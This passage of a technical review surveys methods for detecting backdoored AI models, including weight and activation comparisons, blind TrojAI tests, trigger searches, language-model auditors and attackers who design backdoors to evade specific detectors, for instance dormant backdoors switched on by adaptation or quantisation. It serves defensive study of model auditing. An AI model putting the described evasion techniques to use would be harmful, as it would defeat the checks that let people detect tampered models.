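| Public figure | Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% |

Each of these six models also has a quiet version, trained to leave no trace of the payload on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

Every backdoor also has a matched control, trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Answers from the control for the Musk backdoor, for example, discuss Musk just as often but neutrally.

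Petrowitsch and colleagues chose telling words for each backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale", and scored each method by the best rank that any of these words reached. They picked words that the backdoored model wrote more often than its control on triggered prompts or, for the refusal backdoors, words that it wrote less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal". A real auditor would not have these words, so the ranks measure how prominent the evidence is, not whether an auditor would recognise it.

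The table gives the results for the ordinary backdoors, with the J++-lens for weights and activations. A rank of 1 is best.

| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, control | Activations | Outputs | Outputs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 | 2,118 | 105 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales | 1 | 2,099 | 2 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Refusals, full fine-tune | 7 | 44 | 3,731 | 895 | 5 |
| Refusals, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 714 |
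| Whales by topic | 4 | 730 | 40 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Public figure | 20 | 3,143 | 2,126 | 116 | 1,641 |

The weight method also ranked a telling word in its top four in all six quiet versions. Overall, it placed a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor. It was best or tied for best in ten settings. Diff Mining did about as well on the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, using a much simpler calculation that needs no lens.

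The weight method's results depended heavily on the lens. With the logit lens, the telling words ranked lower in every setting, for example 28th instead of first for the whale backdoor. The J-lens often improved the rankings within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which pushed the telling words down the combined list. The number of directions also mattered. With a single list per layer, "hate" fell from second to 866th.

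Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a simple version of the extraction step in Microsoft's scanner. They sampled 2,000 texts from each suspect model and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in texts from the base model. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. This is further evidence that backdoored models do not always reproduce their triggers, although the test left out the scanner's later steps.

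### Apparent detections that the controls exposed

The weight method picked up the many refusals that both the LoRA refusal backdoor model and its control were trained on. The backdoored model had a telling word in first place, and the control, which refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, had one in second place. Without the control, the method would have seemed to detect the backdoor perfectly. In the full fine-tune, the ranks were 7 and 44, a gap that Petrowitsch and colleagues call small.

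Diff Mining was even more misleading for the full fine-tune. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor looking for tampering with refusals would have suspected the control.

The weight statistic that searches for triggers had the same problem, ranking "Musk" first in the backdoored model and second in its control.

The other four backdoors passed this check, since their telling words ranked no higher than 730th in the controls by weights or outputs. However, none of the controls was fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose that would teach it the payload. "Whale" would probably also rank first in a model fine-tuned for a marine museum. An auditor who knows the model's declared purpose can discount the word there, but should be more concerned if it ranks first in a tax assistant.

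Backdoor examples also made up an unusually large share of the training data, 20 to 50%. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large clean dataset, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the clean examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this case. They also trained each backdoor only once, on one size of model, so differences of a few ranks between methods may be due to chance.

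### Changes that escaped one kind of comparison

The quiet versions show how much ADL and Diff Mining depend on traces in ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two variants of the whale backdoor designed to escape the weight method. One computes exactly the same function as the original backdoored model, but its weights no longer line up with the base model's, so subtracting the base weights gives mostly noise. The other changes only parts of the network that the method does not examine. The table shows the best rank of a whale word.

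| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Quiet version | Weights not lined up | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method kept a whale word in its top ten in every column. Quiet training removes the payload's influence on ordinary predictions, but the model must still contain weights that produce whale words when the trigger appears, and the weight method examines those weights. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's function leaves its predictions unchanged, so the ranks for activations and outputs are identical for the ordinary backdoor and the variant whose weights do not line up.

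Hiding the backdoors from the weight method did little to reduce how often they worked. Both variants that escaped the method mentioned whales on 95 to 98% of triggered prompts, at least as often as the ordinary backdoor. For the backdoor triggered by classical music, the quiet version succeeded on 80% of triggered prompts and the ordinary version on 79%.

The test gave the attacker an advantage, because the quiet training suppressed the same words that Petrowitsch and colleagues used for scoring, as if the attacker knew what the auditor would look for. Other words related to the payload might still have ranked highly. A rank of 101 or 368 is also within the top 1% of the vocabulary, so an auditor who groups related words instead of reading the first ten might notice several about the sea.

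### Activation matching

The methods above compare the suspect model with its base, so the difference they measure includes every effect of honest fine-tuning. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues described a way to remove most of these effects before the comparison. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then use this matched model as the reference.

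The reference model learns to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger, so it picks up the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and, for each prompt, sums the remaining differences between their activations at the last token over the layers. The suspect doesn't have to generate any text. Large differences should occur at the trigger and, more usefully, at prompts that resemble it.

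Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model, with each group on one subject or type of request. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

One suspect model quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. When it wrote freely, only one of its 512 texts was related to this behavior. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above it. Neither group would set off the payload, but the trigger can be inferred quite well from the two together.

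For all suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain to measure how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking, and relevant groups in the first few places add the most to it.

| Suspect | Score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Gemma 2, trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
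| OLMo 3, which learned to cheat automatic graders | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for OLMo 3 is limited evidence that the method detects cheating. Only one group was relevant, and the model's later training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so the method may have detected that training instead.

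The experiments with matched controls raise a similar doubt about the backdoors. The Harry Potter model was trained on obsessive prompts paired with Voldemort quotations and on related prompts paired with normal answers. Haselhorst and colleagues compared it with suspects trained on other subjects and showed that Harry Potter prompts do not score highly in every model. They did not compare it with a model trained on the same prompts without the payload, so some of the signal may come from the subject alone.

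The method is also less informative when the trigger is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. In two of the suspect models, both Llama 2, such a string switches off refusals. The highest-scoring groups were requests that a safe model would refuse. An auditor could infer from this that someone had tampered with the refusals, but could not identify the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. The ordinary backdoor worked every time, and its Harry Potter group ranked first. Of the six models trained to hide it, the one with the most reliable backdoor had the group in 31st place out of 518, and its backdoor worked 48% of the time. In the best-hidden one, the group ranked 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.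 Hiding therefore weakened the backdoor much more than in the quiet versions made by Petrowitsch and colleagues. Still, an attacker who accepts a backdoor that works half the time could push the most telling group well down the auditor's list.

The two studies used different backdoors, and neither applied the other's method, so their results are not directly comparable. Activation matching takes more computation than the other methods because the auditor has to fine-tune a new reference model for every suspect model.

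### Combining methods that fail on different models

Suppose two tests each miss 30% of tampered models. If they miss the same models, together they still miss 30%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they never miss the same model, together they miss none. The benefit of adding a second test therefore depends more on whether it misses the same models as the first than on its own accuracy.

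In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, ADL and Diff Mining both failed on the quiet whale backdoor because they look for traces on ordinary text. An auditor who already uses one of them would therefore gain little protection against quiet backdoors by adding the other. Adding the weight method would have brought "whale" back to first place, and Diff Mining would have done the same for the two variants that the weight method missed.

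Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families, but they tested each evasion separately, so their results do not show how well a combination would work against an attacker who tries to evade every method in it.

Some evasions create a signal that another simple check can detect. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that if a model's weights no longer line up with the base model's, the difference between them would be abnormally large. Such a change would be conspicuous, because ordinary fine-tuning in Khilar's experiments changed the matrices by only about 0.1% of their norm. If the examined matrices are unchanged, the weight method has nothing to analyze, and the auditor should record the result as missing, not as clean. Unchanged matrices alone are no reason for suspicion, because benign LoRA fine-tunes often leave some matrices unchanged too.

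Each additional test also adds false alarms. If an auditor flags every model that fails either of two tests, and each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1 and 2%. To keep it at 1%, the auditor has to require stronger evidence from at least one of the tests before flagging a model, which loses some of the extra detections. None of the three methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared has a known false-positive rate for whole models, because each outputs a list of words that someone has to interpret.

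## Blind tests on collections of clean and tampered models

An auditor deciding whether to reject a model needs to know how often the test flags clean models. A study of a few models gives only a rough estimate, and researchers often choose the threshold using the same models or closely related ones. Tanveer, for example, refined a scanner on the same 22 models used to test it.

In a blind test, the organisers build a large collection of clean and tampered models and keep some of the labels secret. Researchers submit a finished detector, and the organisers measure its false-positive rate on the hidden models. If the hidden models differ from the researchers' own in architecture or training, the test shows whether the detector's threshold transfers to new models.

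Thresholds may leave little room for such differences. The backdoored models on which Khilar developed the token-scoring method scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the detection threshold. Models built on a different base, Qwen, scored 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold, even though Khilar set a separate one for them.

### How TrojAI built its rounds

The largest series of blind tests came from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes 27 datasets with 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Most were small models built for a single task, such as recognising traffic signs, judging the sentiment of a review or detecting malware. Only 194 were large language models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

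NIST ran the tests in rounds, typically publishing a training set of labeled models and keeping a test set and a holdout set private. Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on machines without a network connection. A team could submit about every 12 hours, so it could slowly adapt a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error. NIST could use the holdout set to check for this.

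A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. A small change to an image may alter an inaccurate model's output whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the organisers left out models that were not accurate enough. They also trained some models on correctly labelled images that had the trigger in the wrong place or on the wrong kind of object, so that the trigger alone would not set off the payload.

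False positives remained a major problem. Models sometimes learn shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who finds one can use it much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. One team reduced the resulting false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger merely added features that normally distinguish the two classes, such as a particular person's nose when the classes are two people's faces.

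NIST initially scored the programme's detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% probability of having been tampered with has a loss of 4.6 for that model, compared with 0.69 if it gives 50%. The teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that NIST switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

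However, a high AUROC does not guarantee that a threshold will transfer, as Lelle's adapters showed. In one round, a detector had an AUROC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as assigning every model a 50% probability of tampering. It ranked the models well, but its probabilities would have been a poor basis for deciding which ones to reject.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

One of the teams' two main approaches was weight analysis. They computed statistics of the weights, such as norms and singular values, and trained a classifier on labelled models, a method similar to that of the adapter detectors.

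Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. For an image model, the search starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates how each pixel affects the model's answer, and adjusts the patch until it changes the answer on many images. A very small patch that does this is suspicious. Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. One team solved this by starting with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gradually forcing it towards a single token.

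The table shows the best AUROC in the final report for each approach, in four rounds where both had results.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The first of the two object detection rounds used two architectures and one dataset, while the second used more architectures and several datasets. Trigger inversion lost little accuracy in the second round, but the weight classifier that scored 0.96 in the first fell to 0.52, close to chance. A weight classifier relies on its training examples resembling the suspect model. Trigger inversion doesn't, because it searches each model separately for a trigger.

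Trigger inversion takes a lot of computing time. One weight analysis program processed all the models in a question-answering round in about 50 minutes. Existing trigger inversion programs would have needed an average of 50 hours for a single object detection model, when the limit was 10 minutes. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising parts of the search.

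In an April 2024 round on language models, two detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six were clean, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries, so the detectors almost certainly work on models of this kind. Their false-positive rates are much less certain. Even if a detector flagged none of the six clean models, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

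The backdoors in this round were also unusually easy to find. They had fixed triggers and fixed replies, and a model given the first word of its trigger often completed the rest. For later language models, the organisers used replies that varied with the question, such as a correct answer followed by an advertisement for an invented product.

BAIT was one of the two perfect detectors, but it missed some backdoored models in later tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. This payload search tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model continues it the same way after many ordinary prompts. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

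### Reference models, training and size

TrojAI also tested how much a reference model helps. One team trained a linear classifier directly on the weights, with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights, and kept the other settings the same.

| Round | AUROC with a reference | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
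| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The reference raised the AUROC by up to 0.07 in three rounds. In the varied object detection round, the classifier performed close to chance with or without the reference.

The organisers trained models from scratch where they could, partly because weight analysis was much easier on models fine-tuned from a single base. The linear classifier's developers sorted the numbers in each matrix by size so that they could compare models whose neurons were in different orders.

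Sorting the weights improved detection for models trained from scratch, which came from a separate public competition. The AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognise traffic signs. For fine-tuned image models, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, because it discards the positions of the weights. An auditor therefore has to know whether the suspect model was trained from scratch or fine-tuned before deciding whether to sort.

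The number of labelled examples matters too. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a round with 210 training models spread over nine combinations of task and architecture. This left about 23 models to train each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added the test models to the training data and evaluated on the holdout set, the average AUROC was still only 0.77.

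Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They attribute this to spare capacity in large models, which lets many tiny changes add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. Lelle's results on two sizes of Qwen2.5 fit this pattern. But model size may be only part of the reason, because larger models also produce more statistics, which require more training examples, and the models in the TrojAI comparison had different architectures.

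Some detectors did transfer. One team built a detector for game-playing agents by measuring how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's decisions. It had an AUROC of 0.99 in one game and, with no further tuning, 0.98 in a randomised version of that game.

### Searching for triggers in 800 language models

TrojAI had too few language models to show how trigger searches perform across many kinds of backdoor. *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, contains roughly 800 backdoored models based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads include dropping refusals, labelling harmful requests as safe and writing negatively about a person. The triggers range from a single word to a style of writing. Each configuration has a clean control trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

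The benchmark restricts what the auditor may use, although it is not a blind competition. The auditor has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no reference model or training data.

The most successful method was a simple search that placed each of about 24,000 candidate tokens in roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. This required about 3.6 million prompts for each model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

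These figures overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers added the real trigger to the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The search therefore measures only whether an auditor would recognise the trigger after thinking to try it. Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger from scratch never recovered the real one. They produced jailbreaks instead, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

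Even a trigger's top rank can be meaningless. In one Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also made the model label a harmful request as safe. In another, random tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 345th. *ToxScreen* suggests treating a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. This is a reasonable warning sign, but fine-tuning without malicious intent can also weaken safeguards.

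*ToxScreen* uses a second measurement to help separate triggers from jailbreaks. It estimates how closely the model's internal signal for the behaviour, such as refusal, depends on the model's weights for a given input. Real triggers usually reduced this dependence much more than jailbreaks did, so a cut-off removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.80 in the results but 0.70 in the description of the method, and an auditor would need to check it on new models before relying on it.

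The backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points from those of the clean controls, while the average over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the tone of answers raised it. An auditor without a matched control would not know what score to expect, so this signal is of little use under the benchmark's own restrictions.

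Some of the attacks barely worked. At 70 billion parameters, for example, the strongest backdoor for making answers negative in tone succeeded on only 8% of triggered prompts. Detection rates therefore depend on whether the researchers count a model with a failed backdoor as tampered with.

### Audits by language models

An auditor can also hand the whole investigation to an AI agent. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested this on 217 checkpoints. The researchers had backdoored 114 of them by rewriting a handful of neurons, making 19 versions of each of three base models for each of two trigger types. The other 103 were unedited public models.

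The auditors were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each started a new session for every checkpoint and had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model. Neither received a reference model or any hint about the trigger, payload or location of the edit. The possible verdicts were tampered, clean and undetermined.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
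| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra was reliable when it flagged a model as tampered with. It flagged 83 edited checkpoints and only one clean one, although with 103 clean models the true false-positive rate could still be about 4.5%. But it never judged a model clean, so it can't help an auditor who needs positive assurance that a model is safe.

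Opus 5.5 classified 96 unedited models as clean, but it also classified 47 edited ones as clean. An edited checkpoint was 0.44 times as likely as an unedited one to be classified as clean. If the odds of tampering were 1 in 1,000 before the test, a result of "clean" would lower them only to about 1 in 2,300.

### A classifier built from the audits

Language model audits are slow, so Zeng and colleagues built a quick test from what the auditors had looked at. Each neuron they examined has three sets of weights. Two determine how strongly it responds to an input, and the third determines what it adds to the model's running calculation. Two of the test's measurements, inspired by the audits, identify neurons whose three sets of weights have unusually large or small norms compared with those of their neighbours.

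Zeng and colleagues derived three more measurements from how they had made the edits. They used these to check whether a neuron's two sets of input weights point in the same direction, whether its output points towards a particular token, and whether that output is unusually large. They fitted a logistic regression to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean.

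| Measurements | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two inspired by the audits | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three based on how the edit works | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The low false-positive rate depended on knowing how the attack works. With only the two measurements inspired by the audits, the classifier flagged ten of the 31 clean checkpoints instead of three. An auditor checking for an unfamiliar kind of edit may therefore see many more false alarms.

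The test was also fairly easy, because the edited checkpoints in both groups came from the same three base models and the same family of edits. Every edited test checkpoint therefore probably closely resembled others in the training group. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested other kinds of edit. With only 31 clean models in the sample, the three false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 23%.

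### What the error rates mean when tampering is rare

More than half the checkpoints in this collection were edited, so most of the flagged ones had been tampered with. Suppose instead that only 10 of 10,000 models are tampered with, as in the earlier hub example, and that the classifier's measured rates stay the same.

- Tampered models flagged: 10 × 0.914 = about 9
- Clean models flagged: 9,990 × 0.0968 = about 967
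- Share of flags that are correct: 9.1 / (9.1 + 967) = 0.9%

A flag raises the probability that a model was tampered with from 0.1% to 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged models would still be clean.

A second test can remove many false alarms if the auditor reports tampering only in models that fail both. The table assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

| Tests that a model must fail | Tampered models found | False alarms | Correct accusations |
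|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.1 | 967 | 0.9% |
| Classifier and a second test with the same error rates | 8.4 | 94 | 8.2% |
| Classifier and a second test with Astra's error rates | 6.7 | 9.4 | 41% |

Running the classifier first also saves time. Astra's audits take up to two hours each, so auditing all 10,000 models could take 20,000 hours. Auditing only the 976 models that the classifier flagged would take at most about 1,950 hours.

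Independence is doubtful for this pair, because both tests rely on unusual weights and Astra's audits helped inspire the classifier. At its measured rate, the classifier would flag about ten of the 103 clean checkpoints. If Astra's one false alarm were among those ten, Astra would wrongly confirm about a tenth of the classifier's false alarms, not a hundredth. That would leave roughly 97 false alarms instead of nine, and only about 6% of the accusations would be correct. A second test that relies on different evidence, such as the model's behaviour when given a suspected trigger, is less likely to repeat the first test's mistakes.

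If a single test finds nine of the ten tampered models, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the accusations to be correct. To establish such a low rate at 95% confidence, the auditor would have to run the test on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues had 31 clean test checkpoints, and TrojAI's language model datasets contained 194 models in total, including the tampered ones.

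## Experiments in which the attacker knows the test

Most of the detection rates so far come from attackers who did not try to avoid the test. A real attacker may well try, because researchers usually publish their detectors, often with the code. Khilar therefore applies Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography which assumes that the opponent knows everything about the system except its secret key. An adaptive attacker knows which statistic the auditor computes and designs the change so that the statistic does not reveal it.

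To find out what an attacker gives up by evading a test, researchers compare an ordinary backdoor with a version designed to avoid detection. For each, they measure the attack success rate, the model's performance on ordinary inputs and how well the test detects the backdoor. The attacker gives up nothing if only detection falls, but loses something if the backdoor works less often or the model performs worse on ordinary inputs. A fall in detection means little without the other two figures, because a model that passes the test with a backdoor that no longer works does little harm.

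### Four blind spots

A test can miss a working backdoor for four main reasons.

| Reason for the miss | Check that covers it |
|---|---|
| The change is in a part of the model that the test does not cover. | Compare all the weights with the reference, and compare outputs, which depend on the whole model. |
| The statistic stays within the range of honest models. | Compute a second statistic from a different kind of evidence. |
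| The hidden behaviour leaves no trace on the test inputs. | Compare the weights, which needs no inputs. |
| The behaviour appears only after someone adapts or quantises the model. | Repeat the audit on the final version. |

These checks only partly close the gaps. For instance, comparing all the weights reveals little about a full fine-tune, which changes nearly all of them anyway.

### Khilar's attempts to evade the token-scoring test

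Khilar's test scores each token by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. The test identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Khilar then built models designed to evade the test.

| Attacker's approach | Trigger token recovered | Backdoors lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted where the backdoor was written | 12 of 14 models | None reported |
| Did the same and concealed it | 10 of 12 | None reported |
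| Wrote outside the test's range and concealed it, first version | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Wrote outside the test's range and concealed it, second version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Optimised the backdoor against the statistic | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The test still caught most attackers who only restricted where they wrote. But the models in the first two rows had only six triggers between them, and every miss came from one trigger, "Pelican dossier:". For that trigger, the test returned a related word, such as "hawk" or "folder". If we count triggers instead of models, the test fully succeeded on five out of six.

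The first version of the third approach destroyed half the backdoors. The damage depended on the trigger, as two triggers stopped working in both training runs and two kept working in both. The second version was just as hard to detect and destroyed none. An attacker would therefore have no reason to choose the first, and its losses don't show that evading detection has to damage backdoors.

Khilar considers the last row the most serious result. The attack success rate was 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions was 88%, the same as without the evasion. The evidence is thin, though, because the eight models had only two triggers, with four versions of each and one training run per version. One trigger also stayed among the ten highest-ranked tokens in the vocabulary, while the other fell to between 161st and 863rd place.

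Detecting a backdoor was easier than identifying its trigger. After rescaling, Khilar's detection score flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspect models, including some whose attackers had restricted or concealed their changes. The run did not include the models optimised against the statistic.

### Backdoors that wait for a later step

A backdoor can also pass a test because it doesn't work yet. *BadBone*, published in June 2026, planted such backdoors in image models. They work only if the image contains the trigger and the victim has adapted the model by prompt learning, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that, in one test, the trigger succeeded on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model,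 and on close to 99% afterward.

Two standard scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six dormant models as clean. A third, MNTD, detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the others. All three look for abnormal responses, and a dormant model gives none. Of two defences that try to remove backdoors, one left the backdoor in place and the other suppressed it but damaged the model too much for practical use. None of the three scanners compares a model with a clean original, so these failures don't show that the dormant models would pass such a comparison.

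The attacker has to prepare the backdoor for a particular task without knowing exactly what the victim's task will be. A dataset with roughly similar content was enough. In one case the attacker's guess was far from the real task, and although the trigger still worked, the adapted model was nearly useless for that task, so a victim would probably have noticed and discarded it. The attack also requires the victim to use prompt learning and to follow the publisher's advice on matching the model's original categories to the new ones. Help Net Security reports no known case outside the laboratory.

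Quantisation can also switch on hidden behaviour, without a trigger phrase. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested three attacks of this kind, each with three payloads. The table shows how often each payload appeared in Llama-3.2-3B, as a range across the three attacks.

| Payload | Full precision | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts the attacker's content | 0% | 16.0 to 54.9% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 to 0.9% | 12.7 to 95.1% |
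| Complies with harmful requests | 0 to 5.1% | 85.1 to 91.1% |

An auditor who tested only the full-precision file would see almost nothing wrong. The quantised file is easier to judge than most backdoored models because quantisation itself is the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to search for one. A few hundred ordinary prompts would reveal a model that refuses 95% of harmless requests.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, note that small differences in how quantisation methods round or scale can strongly affect whether such an attack works. If one 4-bit version of a model passes a test, another 4-bit version made with a different tool could therefore still fail it.

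### What attackers gave up to stay hidden

Several studies conclude that an attacker has to choose between stealth and a strong backdoor. *PEFTGuard*, which trains a neural network to recognise backdoored adapters, supports this with tests against attackers who had trained their own copy of the detector. Random changes to an adapter's weights never got past the detector, even when they reduced ordinary accuracy from 97% to 65%. Changes optimised against the copy got past the detector but also weakened the backdoor.

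Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *SpecGuard* about a test that monitors a model in use. Many services speed up a large model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens. The large model then accepts or rejects each one. A clean draft model doesn't predict the payload, so the acceptance rate usually drops when a trigger appears. The test flags individual prompts with an unusual acceptance rate, and had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 on four ordinary backdoors.

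The table compares these results with Khilar's and with those of *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), which introduced MNTD. The ordinary backdoors in the first five rows worked on nearly every triggered input.

| Test and attacker | Detection after evasion | Attack success after evasion |
|---|---|---|
| *PEFTGuard*, moderate evasion | 35% of adapters caught | 79% |
| *PEFTGuard*, strong evasion | No adapters caught | 46% |
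| *SpecGuard*, attacker who ignored the draft model | AUROC 0.602 | 8% |
| *SpecGuard*, attacker who used the draft model | AUROC 0.557 | 92% |
| Khilar, attacker who optimised against the statistic | No triggers named | 100% |
| MNTD, attacker with full knowledge | No models caught | Almost unchanged |

The first three rows show a clear trade-off between hiding the backdoor and keeping it effective, but the other three show little or none. In the fourth row, the test was barely better than guessing while the backdoor still worked 92% of the time. Wen, Salem and colleagues nevertheless write that no attacker in their experiments achieved both high success and low detectability. Their broader point has some support, because the attacker could stay both hidden and effective only within a narrow range. Slightly more effort to hide cut the success rate to 23%.

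The *PEFTGuard* averages may also overstate how much evading the detector weakens a backdoor. Under strong evasion, the mean attack success rate was 0.455 and the standard deviation was 0.481, close to the maximum of about 0.498 for rates between 0 and 1 with that mean. If the spread is across adapters, as seems likely, most adapters either kept their backdoor almost intact or lost it almost completely. Close to half would then have evaded the detector with a working backdoor, and an attacker needs only one. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 96.9%, almost the same as before.

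How much an attacker must weaken a backdoor to pass a test seems to depend on whether the test measures the harmful behaviour or a by-product of it. The acceptance rate reflects what the model writes when the trigger appears, so an attacker who wants a normal acceptance rate usually has to make the answer more normal. Khilar's statistic measures a trace in the weights. Restoring all the weights it uses barely weakened the backdoor, so an attacker can remove the trace and keep the backdoor. The same reasoning fits the quiet backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues made, which left no trace in ordinary predictions and worked as often as before.

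Measuring behaviour helps less when the payload resembles a normal answer. Wen, Salem and colleagues trained a model to promote a chosen brand in conversations about technology. Although this backdoor was not designed to evade the test, the test's AUROC was only 0.572. The promotion appeared in 44% of the conversations where it was meant to. In contrast, the AUROC was 0.927 for a payload that inserted a security flaw into otherwise ordinary code.

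An attacker may accept a lower success rate. If a backdoor works on 8% of triggered prompts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. The low rate therefore matters little to an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success, but an attacker who needs the backdoor to work the first time has only an 8% chance.

However, weak backdoors are not always harder to detect. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI detectors on question-answering models whose backdoors had failed the programme's minimum standard. Most of these models had attack-success scores between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with at least 0.75 for the official models. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. In a later round with language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors varied widely on weak ones, with the worst results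 close to chance. That comparison included only 12 weakly backdoored models, and "weak" meant any success rate up to 95%, so it can't show how detection changes as a backdoor gets weaker.

### Randomised and undisclosed tests

A defender can respond by keeping part of the test unpredictable. MNTD gives the suspect model ten carefully chosen inputs and uses a classifier to judge the outputs. The attacker in the table knew both the inputs and the classifier. In a second version, the defender gives the classifier random weights and then chooses inputs that work well with it. The attacker knows this procedure but not the weights, so has to practise on a classifier with different ones.

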